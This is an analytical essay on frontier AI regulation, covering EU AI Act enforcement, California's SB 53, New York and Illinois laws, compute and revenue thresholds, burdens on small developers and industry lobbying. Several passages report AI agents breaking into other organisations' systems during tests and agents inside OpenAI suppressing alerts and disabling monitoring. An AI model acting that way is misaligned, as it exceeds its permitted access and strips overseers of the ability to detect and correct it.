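The European Commission used its new powers less than a month after gaining them. On 29 August it sent AI companies formal requests for information, a preliminary step that can lead to formal proceedings, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests were about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the requests about training data, whereas Boursorama's *après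 une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* gives more than 30 as the total for both kinds.

The Commission at first named no recipients, but cash.ch later reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks by their models. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, but a misleading answer can lead to a fine, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

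A large maximum fine deters companies only if they expect the Commission to use it. Researchers and campaigners made this argument in a letter before the powers took effect, and one of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also describes American pressure that might hold officials back. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Even so, the Commission could be quite timid and still give companies more reason to be careful than California does, because in the example above a 0.3% chance of the full fine is enough.

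### What customers and investors can learn

A careful company can gain from published test results if buyers read them, understand them and prefer the safer model. But this affects how much safety work the company does only if its managers expect it when they decide.

Comparing companies' safety results is often the hardest step. If one company reports that its model helped 12% of novices plan an attack, while another reports only that its model stayed below the company's "High" threshold, a buyer can't tell which is safer. SB 53 does little to help, because it doesn't make companies run the same tests. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it also requires less information than the earlier bill did and drops some disclosures about testing. In Europe, the risk reports go to the AI Office, so customers may never see them.

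Customers may also not care about the risks in these reports. A bank will worry that an AI agent could leak its data, and might pay more for one that reliably follows instructions. It has much less reason to pay more for a model that won't help a stranger make a biological weapon. Investors have a wider interest, since they lose money if a catastrophe ruins the company. But they will worry about this only if they expect the company to have to pay for the damage, so investor pressure depends partly on fines and lawsuits.

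Incident reports are even less useful to buyers. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the state's public report on incidents will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. A customer could learn that six serious incidents had occurred, but not which company caused them. Anonymity may encourage companies to report incidents, but it also means they lose no customers when they do. There seems to be no public count yet of the reports companies have filed.

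A company can report only the incidents it notices, and SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when it discovers one. This gives companies an incentive to monitor their models less, since a company that barely watches its models will have fewer incidents to report than one that watches them closely, and may look safer. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face.

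As a remedy, OpenAI wants California to amend SB 53, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as attempts to get past another organisation's security, so a company that failed to monitor would be breaking the law.

The information can still be useful even if no customer acts on it. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence on AI risks that can guide later policy. By that standard, the law could succeed without changing any company's incentives this year. But the evidence that prompted calls to strengthen the law came from an attack that it did not require OpenAI to report.

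### What courts and insurers can use

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that people harmed by a company's violation of SB 53 cannot sue under the law itself. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes the removal of liability provisions, after lobbying by the technology industry, as one of the concessions needed to pass the law.

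Victims can still sue for negligence, and the documents that SB 53 requires may help them. Suppose a company's framework requires a filter for any model above a certain threshold, and its report shows that its model exceeded the threshold. If the company released the model without the filter, a victim's lawyer can use the company's own words to show that it knew about the danger and what to do about it. Bonta is using OpenAI's statements in a similar way. He argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, and that the attack shows these assurances were misleading.

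Proving what caused the harm is harder. Hugging Face could trace the intrusion to particular agents. The victims of a biological attack would have to show that it would have failed without one company's model, even though the attackers may also have used textbooks and other models. Companies therefore have more reason to worry about lawsuits over hacking by their own agents than over what their customers do.

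Insurers could turn these distant threats into a yearly premium. If an insurer thinks a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim, it has to charge at least $5 million a year to cover the expected loss. If good audits convince it that the chance is only 0.5%, it can charge half as much. That saves the company $2.5 million a year, which is more than SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. But insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate such odds. An insurer that can't tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk will charge the same for both, or refuse to cover them. The policy may also limit what the insurer pays. With a limit of $50 million, halving the risk saves the company only $250,000 a year.

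### What employees can report

Employees can make every kind of penalty more likely, because they may see a skipped test long before anyone outside does. For a penalty to follow, an employee has to recognise the problem as a violation and be willing to risk their career to report it, and an official has to act on the report. SB 53 helps with the first two steps. It requires developers to give safety staff a clear notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it, according to Morrison Foerster. An employee who suffers retaliation can also sue the company, as the National Law Review notes, even though the victims of an accident can't sue under the same law.

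Whistleblower protection deters violations much more when fines are large. If protected employees raise the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty for one violation of SB 53 rises from $100,000 to $500,000 at most, which is hardly noticeable for a company with $47 billion in revenue. With an EU fine of $1.4 billion, the same increase in detection adds $560 million. The EU has both large fines and whistleblower protection, since its general whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, while California protects safety staff but has only small fines.

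Employees also can't report what they don't know. If some OpenAI staff ignored signs that agents had escaped, a worried colleague could have reported it, but no legal protection would have helped if everybody missed the signs. This may become a bigger problem as agents become able to hide those signs. Bonta says OpenAI discovered agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

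### Whether rivals pay the same

The argument from the two-company game was that a careful company should not lose customers to a careless one. SB 53 achieves this for a few duties. Every large frontier developer must write a framework, publish reports and run an internal channel for complaints, so doing these things puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others.

But most of the cost of safety comes from tests, safeguards and delays, and each company sets its own requirements for these in its framework. Suppose company A's framework requires a two-week test before every release, and company B's requires "appropriate" testing, which B finishes in two days. SB 53 requires A to complete its two-week test or risk a fine, but lets B release its model 12 days sooner. The law leaves the more careful company slightly worse off, because before SB 53 it could have skipped the test in an emergency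 without breaking the law.

A duty that is the same for every company would avoid this problem. OpenAI's proposed monitoring rule is one example, because every company would have to pay for monitoring. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, so the rule might cost it less than it would cost its rivals. That may be part of the rule's appeal to OpenAI, but it is not a good reason to reject the rule.

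Lawsuits have the opposite effect. If Bonta wins, the court's order will bind OpenAI but not Anthropic, even though Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is self-serving, but unequal treatment is a real problem for a policy meant to treat competitors equally. Other companies may become more careful to avoid a similar suit, but until they do, OpenAI alone would bear the cost of the order.

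### Why promises may become vaguer

Company A can escape its disadvantage by making its framework as vague as B's, because vague promises are harder for the state to enforce. Its incentive to do so depends on the size of the fine.

Suppose a company thinks it has a 20% chance of breaking a particular promise next year. The state has a 50% chance of proving the breach if the promise is exact and a 5% chance if it is vague. With a fine of $1 million, the exact promise has an expected cost of $100,000 and the vague one $10,000. A company with billions in revenue is unlikely to weaken its safety policy to save $90,000. With a fine of $1.4 billion, the expected costs are $140 million and $14 million, so the company has a strong reason to be vague.

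So if California raised its fines and changed nothing else, it could end up with worse frameworks. The EU can threaten larger fines with less danger of this, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks however vague their frameworks are. California would need a similar minimum standard before much larger fines made sense.

Companies have a reason to be vague besides avoiding fines, because an exact promise can also become evidence in a negligence suit or a consumer case. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, ambiguity let OpenAI argue that the Midas Project had misread its framework. OpenAI could not have argued this if the framework had said plainly that every model with high cyber risk needs the extra safeguards. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they interpreted frameworks the same way, ambiguity would become a risk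 for the company instead of a defence.

It is hard to tell from the frameworks themselves whether SB 53 has made them vaguer. Before the law took effect, xAI changed "would" to "may", and Google DeepMind replaced a numerical threshold with a looser phrase. About two months after it took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but blamed competition. Companies were clearly weakening their promises for other reasons, so anyone who simply compares texts from 2025 and 2026 could blame the law for changes that would have happened anyway.

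Such a comparison could also miss a change that the law caused. OpenAI keeps one framework for its legal duties and another for its broader approach. A company that does this can leave its ambitious promises in the voluntary document and put as little as possible in the legal one. The state can then enforce fewer of the company's promises, even if neither text becomes vaguer. California could limit this by asking for more detail in the legal document. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

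## Do the rules burden smaller developers?

A more detailed legal framework would be easier to enforce but would take more work to comply with, and small companies have the fewest people to do that work. Someone has to read the statute, document the tests and answer the regulator's letters, and much of this takes as long at a company with 20 employees as at one with 5,000. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. The smaller company probably has no lawyer on staff, so it has to hire one or have its founders do the work instead of improving their product.

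A law can also cost a company money without ever applying to it. An investor may offer a start-up less if nobody can tell whether the rules will cover it in three years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's complaint that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". California's SB 53 gives investors another reason to worry, because the legislature warns in its findings (AGORA's copy) that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

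The $2 million is an invented figure, because there seems to be no official or independent estimate of what any of these laws costs a company. Three trade groups told California's legislature that SB 53 would impose "significant costs" on responsible developers, but the excerpt of their letter in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) includes no figure.

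### Who the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois exempt small companies from most of their rules. All three use the two tests in SB 53. A company is a frontier developer if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a large frontier developer if its yearly revenue is also over $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that total, so a frontier start-up controlled by a technology giant would be classed as large.

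| Law or bill | Training computation | Further test for the full duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue last year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue last year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue last year |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Over 10²⁵ (presumed systemic risk) | None |
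| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $100 million spent on computation to train the model |

Nobody seems to have published how many companies each law covers. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, named only OpenAI and xAI as known to meet both tests in an earlier draft of SB 53, which set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. One company can release several models a year, so the number of companies will be smaller. Illinois should soon have a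 better figure, because its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee from January 2027.

California and Illinois require frontier developers below the revenue threshold to provide only incident reports and a few basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and the kinds of output it produces. These developers may not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but they don't need a framework or, in Illinois, an audit. SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, although California's attorney general might still use the state's unfair competition law against a smaller one. New York exempts academic research and charges only large developers for the cost of oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

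The computation test alone excludes most start-ups. Experts cited in *SB 53 FAQs* estimate that a training run at the threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. If the figure is $70 million, a company that can afford the run could probably also afford $2 million for compliance, which would add about 3% to the cost. So the company in the first example, with $10 million in revenue and a 20% burden, is either outside the state laws or has rich investors, in which case it still owes only the short report.

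The objection is stronger in Europe. If training costs are proportional to computation, a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million to train. A company with $10 million in revenue might be able to afford that with investors' help. It would then have to meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, unless it could rebut the presumption that its model poses such a risk. A $2 million compliance bill would equal about 29% of its training cost.

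Any fixed line also gives companies a reason to stay just below it, a concern that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports from critics. The revenue line probably won't have much of this effect. A company with $490 million in revenue that turned down a $50 million contract to stay below the line would lose $5 million in profit at a 10% margin, more than the $2 million it would save. Companies have more reason to stay below the computation line, because training with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.1 × 10²⁶ uses only 10% less computation and will probably produce a model that is nearly as good. A company of any size could avoid every duty in the three state laws this way.

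### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that whether rules apply should depend on the developer, not on how much computation went into a particular model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent over $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to spend that much this year. They estimate that five to ten companies are at the American frontier.

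Their main evidence is o1, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It improved on earlier models by spending longer on each answer, not by using vastly more training computation. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Training computation is a poor guide to danger if a company can get more capability by giving a model longer to answer, or by running hundreds of small models together.

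Counting the computation is also hard. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write practice problems for it. The total passes 10²⁶ only if the practice problems count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count computation from failed runs that a company has to restart, and from models that keep learning after release. States with similar statutes might answer these questions differently. A company with a large legal department can work through or exploit these questions more easily than a start-up can, whereas even a very small company knows whether it spends $1 billion a year.

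Some dangers don't come from any one model. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's internal safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as firms because their products change quickly and a failure in one process can suddenly make a safe product risky. They contrast banks with drugs, which regulators approve one by one because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

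Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a law covering only the biggest spenders has two weaknesses. The first is that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries so that none reaches $1 billion. They think courts could handle this with tests of common control, which banking law already uses, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leaders. The second, more serious weakness is that the law will not cover models well behind the frontier if those models become able to help with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this, although they think the frontier companies would still need rules of their own.

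The expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after his veto also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. It also said such thresholds may cover large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. This second criticism applies more to SB 53's test, which counts revenue from any source, than to a test that counts only AI spending.

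Three invented companies show how much depends on the choice of test. Assume that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million and that all three offer their models in California and Europe:

| Company | SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | SB 1047 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI; model of 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Light duties | Covered | Covered | Covered |
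| Carmaker with $50 billion in revenue that spends $150 million a year on AI; model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Full duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Lab with $600 million in revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI; model of 2 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

SB 53 regulates the carmaker more strictly than the start-up, although the start-up spends ten times as much on AI and has the larger model. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, but it makes sense if the aim is to spare companies that have no income to pay for compliance. The FRONTIER Act, which combines the approaches, would also place the start-up in the group with the lightest requirements until its revenue passed $50 million.

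### How a computation threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. The later model could be as dangerous as the original, but none of the three state laws would cover it. The EU's presumption would barely apply after two years and would stop applying in the third.

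Hardware is also getting cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $70 million today will cost $17.5 million in four years. More companies will then cross the threshold, many with models far behind the best. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that cheaper computing and continued investment could widen the law's reach.

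In the American states, the revenue cutoff protects most of these newcomers. A company that crosses 10²⁶ operations with $20 million in revenue must file the short report and do little else. In those states, an ageing compute threshold is therefore a bigger problem for safety than for small developers. The EU has no revenue cutoff, so the full duties would apply to newcomers there.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's coverage test every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether companies can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. Those criteria should reduce the uncertainty that worries investors, but the legislature has to act before the test changes. European officials have more freedom because they can treat a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations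 as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. A scientific panel can also alert them to models that the numerical thresholds don't cover. This flexibility makes the rule harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for companies to predict whether the rule will apply to them.

On the two assumptions above, matching today's 10²⁶ model two years from now would cost about $4 million in computation. If a legislature lowered the threshold to cover such models, it would also regulate the small companies it had meant to spare. Keeping the revenue line would leave those companies with very few duties. If efficiency keeps improving this fast, lawmakers will eventually have to choose between exempting small developers and covering every dangerous model, even if they review the rules.

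New York's original RAISE Act partly took the second option. The New York State Senate text from before the amendments defined "knowledge distillation" as training a small model with the help of a larger one to give it similar abilities. It counted a company as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model whose computation cost over $5 million and had spent over $100 million on computation. The amendment replaced these spending thresholds with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

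### What SB 1047 might have done to companies it didn't cover

SB 1047 would have required a developer to put safeguards in place before training a covered model, including protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or over $500 million in damage, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the thresholds.

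These duties applied only to companies that spent over $100 million on computation for one model, so they would have covered few start-ups directly. The better objection was that small companies depend on large ones, since many build their products on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The developer of such a model can't switch off copies on other people's computers. SB 1047's final text addressed the most obvious form of this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. But the developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and it could not recall the weights if someone removed the safeguards. A cautious company might have stopped publishing weights, and start-ups that relied on them would have had to pay for another model. Since the bill never took effect, nobody knows whether this would have happened.

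The final text reduced the burden on companies that modify models. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would have taken on the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. A firm spending $50,000 to adapt a model for dentists would have been far below that threshold. However, operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers meant to train a covered model, with fines starting at $50,000. A start-up renting such a cluster might have had to answer questions about its plans even if its model was far too small to be covered.

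Newsom mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation in his veto message, but his main objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is almost the reverse of the objection that the rules burden small developers. The trade groups later made a similar argument against SB 53, objecting that it left out small developers with powerful models. They were asking for a law that covered more small companies, or at least using the gap as a reason to oppose the bill.

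SB 53 puts no duties on computing providers, but it treats publishing a frontier model's weights as a release, so an open-weight developer must publish the transparency report. The trade groups wanted the law to say that a developer's duties end when an unrelated company substantially modifies its model, but SB 53 has no such clause. Hochul dealt with part of this problem in her memo on signing New York's RAISE Act. A developer reporting an incident with a model someone else has modified may explain the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

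The rules could also burden companies that adapt existing models. All three states count the original training run together with later modifications. Suppose a bank with $5 billion in revenue downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and adapts it with a tiny fraction of that amount. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computation that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the bank is probably not covered. Illinois's definition omits those words and refers to someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", so a lawyer could argue that the original run counts against the bank. If that argument succeeded, the bank would need a framework and a yearly audit for a model it had barely changed. The legislature probably didn't intend this, and a sentence of official guidance could rule it out.

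Ordinary business customers have no duties under these laws, but they may still have extra work. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* expects restrictions on use to become standard in contracts with AI suppliers, and advises customers to update their internal policies and include suppliers' safety reports in their purchasing checks. A small customer might spend several days on this, but one that already checks its suppliers could save time because the reports will be public.

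A law on how businesses use AI could burden them far more. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or other services. They argue that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill exempted companies that met the federal definition of a small business. But a medium-sized company with no AI developers could have faced more paperwork than a start-up training a frontier model does under SB 53.

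### Do differing state laws hurt small companies most?

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for smaller businesses and drive some services out of certain states. His examples, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), include laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. His economic argument is plausible. If ten states each added $100,000 in legal costs, the $1 million total would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.2% for one that earns $500 million.

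The example doesn't fit the frontier laws very well, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law follows the same template as California's and New York's. For a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less, the laws differ mainly in their deadlines for reporting incidents, and reporting within 72 hours meets all three. The expensive differences, such as Illinois's yearly audit and the charges in Illinois and New York, apply only to companies with more revenue than that. So far, the patchwork of frontier laws costs large developers more than small ones, even as a share of revenue, because most small developers pay nothing.

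That could change as more states legislate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the same panel that he will bring back his bill on safety protocols and incident reports, and that Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits. New state laws will add little burden for small developers if they copy California's thresholds, but if each state writes its own definition of a frontier model, a small company may need legal advice in every state just to find out that it is exempt.

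## Do the rules protect the largest companies from competition?

The laws exempt start-ups, but they could still help the biggest developers. OpenAI may worry less about a company with 20 employees than about one with $600 million in revenue, which has to comply with SB 53 in full, or about cheap open-weight models, which a future rule might restrict. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown by asking when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Industries do often ask for regulation that doesn't bankrupt them, and economists have long studied why.

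### What an industry can gain from regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit". Unlike a company, the state can forbid people to compete. An industry often prefers this protection for its existing companies to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter.

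One of his examples is American trucking, where many carriers needed a federal certificate to carry goods between states. Between 1944 and 1959, firms filed about 43,000 new applications, yet the number of operating carriers fell from 21,044 to 15,923 while freight volume grew immensely.

Voters tolerate rules that protect large companies because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and earns five companies $10 million each. The public loses twice what the companies gain, but few people will spend time fighting a rule that costs them $1, while each company would willingly spend $5 million campaigning for it.

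An industry can also use a safety rule to restrict a substitute for its product. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. A heavy truck damages a road equally in both cases, so the difference in limits reflected competition with the railways rather than safety.

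The theory predicts that leading AI companies will ask for rules requiring newcomers to get a licence before training or releasing a powerful model. They will also seek limits on open-weight models, which threaten them as trucks threatened the railways. The theory also predicts resistance from groups that stand to lose a lot of money. Stigler found that states with large herds were slower to license vets, whose fees livestock farmers would have had to pay. The equivalents of those farmers in AI are chipmakers, investors in start-ups and businesses that buy AI.

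Stigler's theory is hard to test because it also explains rules that favor small firms. He noted that politicians often treat small firms generously because they have votes. Under the American oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. An exemption for small AI developers therefore fits his theory as well as it fits the view that legislators are protecting the public. His statistical evidence was also weak. In his analysis of when states began licensing 11 occupations, only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, though all nine were in the direction he expected.

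A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now associate it with him. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can make people safer overall and still favour large firms. Established drug companies can afford the trials regulators require far more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks disappeared after the costly Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010.

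### When a rule costs rivals more

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a single company can gain from a rule that costs it money. In their model, one large company leads the market and many small rivals sell as much as they profitably can at the going price. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they sell less and the leader can charge more. The leader gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If the leader keeps its output constant, the model implies that

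price rise = rivals' extra cost ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ (*s* × rivals' market share)).

When the price rises by 1%, customers buy *d*% less and rivals offer *s*% more. Suppose the rivals have half the market, *s* is 1, and the rule costs the leader $1 per customer.

| Situation | Rivals' extra cost | Price rise | Leader's result per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers stay (*d* = 0.5) | $4 | $2.00 | Gains $1.00 |
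| Many customers leave (*d* = 2) | $4 | $0.80 | Loses $0.20 |
| The law exempts the rivals | $0 | $0 | Loses $1.00 |

Salop and Scheffman say that a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the market leader, most likely when the leader already meets the standard. In a price war, the leader would have to lose money before it could drive rivals out.

Under the model, a leading AI company will want its own practices to become the standard and will not want its rivals exempted. For small developers, SB 53 resembles the last row of the table. The hypothetical $2 million compliance cost would be 0.3% of revenue for a rival that takes in $600 million, which is unlikely to drive it out of business. Most of that cost also does not depend on how many customers the rival has, so it gives the rival little reason to raise its price. A compulsory delay before each release, or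 a ban on publishing weights, would harm the rival much more.

### What happened after the EU's privacy law

The most relevant evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 of the world's top websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the top vendors than the others, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase was among vendors that use personal data, which suggests that the law caused it.

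An earlier version of the study by Johnson and colleagues found that both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

The GDPR harmed apps more. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. That estimate excludes the value of better privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

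These studies are good evidence that a costly law can favour large companies, but weaker evidence about SB 53, because the GDPR covers companies of every size. A two-person app business had to comply with the GDPR or leave the market, whereas SB 53 would almost certainly exempt a two-person AI company. The GDPR also affected markets with thousands of small competitors, while very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, even without regulation.

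Part of the GDPR's effect on competition could still carry over to AI, even if start-ups are exempt from the rules. Johnson and colleagues' slides, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), suggest that large vendors have more resources for compliance and that websites may prefer them for their better products. A website that shares data with a vendor also takes on legal risk itself, so it has a reason to stick with vendors it trusts to comply. A bank that chooses an AI supplier might likewise ask for a published safety framework and an audit report. An exempt start-up has neither, and may have to produce them anyway to win the contract.

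### Who backed which bills

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the bill with the heaviest duties. Anthropic criticised an early version, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next year, and the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that it also supports New York's efforts. The article, from June 2026, says OpenAI wants regulation only at the federal level. By 9 September, OpenAI was presenting itself as a supporter of state laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He also endorsed four California bills that had just passed the legislature, including some that OpenAI had previously declined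 to endorse. He said OpenAI had changed its position because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

Two of the four bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside assessors and auditors. AB 1864 costs OpenAI little because it applies to companies that make DNA or the equipment for making it. The remaining bill, SB 1119, fits Salop and Scheffman's account better than any of the frontier laws do. It requires companion chatbots for children and teenagers to have age checks, parental controls and independent audits, and OpenAI says it has already built similar protections into ChatGPT. If a small chatbot company has to build them from scratch, it will pay more per customer than OpenAI does, though the bill might still be good for children.

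OpenAI's lobbyists are backing parts of the FRONTIER Act in Congress, according to a Washington Examiner report cited in Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But the companies don't all agree. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, report that Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release and never mentions outside audits in his essay setting out Meta's position, while Google's proposal includes yearly audits.

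The industry also funded opposing sides in the November 2026 elections. Public First campaigns for stricter rules, and Leading the Future campaigns for light federal regulation. Both are networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections.

| Network | Main donors | Spending on the elections | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
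| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so the group's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. Anthropic had pledged $20 million to Public First in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put Anthropic's share at half of the $80 million that Public First's super PAC had raised. The Los Angeles Times also reported in February that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests through two super PACs.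 One of the two aims partly to counter state regulation of AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million to help him reach Congress, Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him, and he lost his primary. OpenAI says it supported his law and is independent of Leading the Future, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the group's campaign against him. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of giving the group another $25 million in September.

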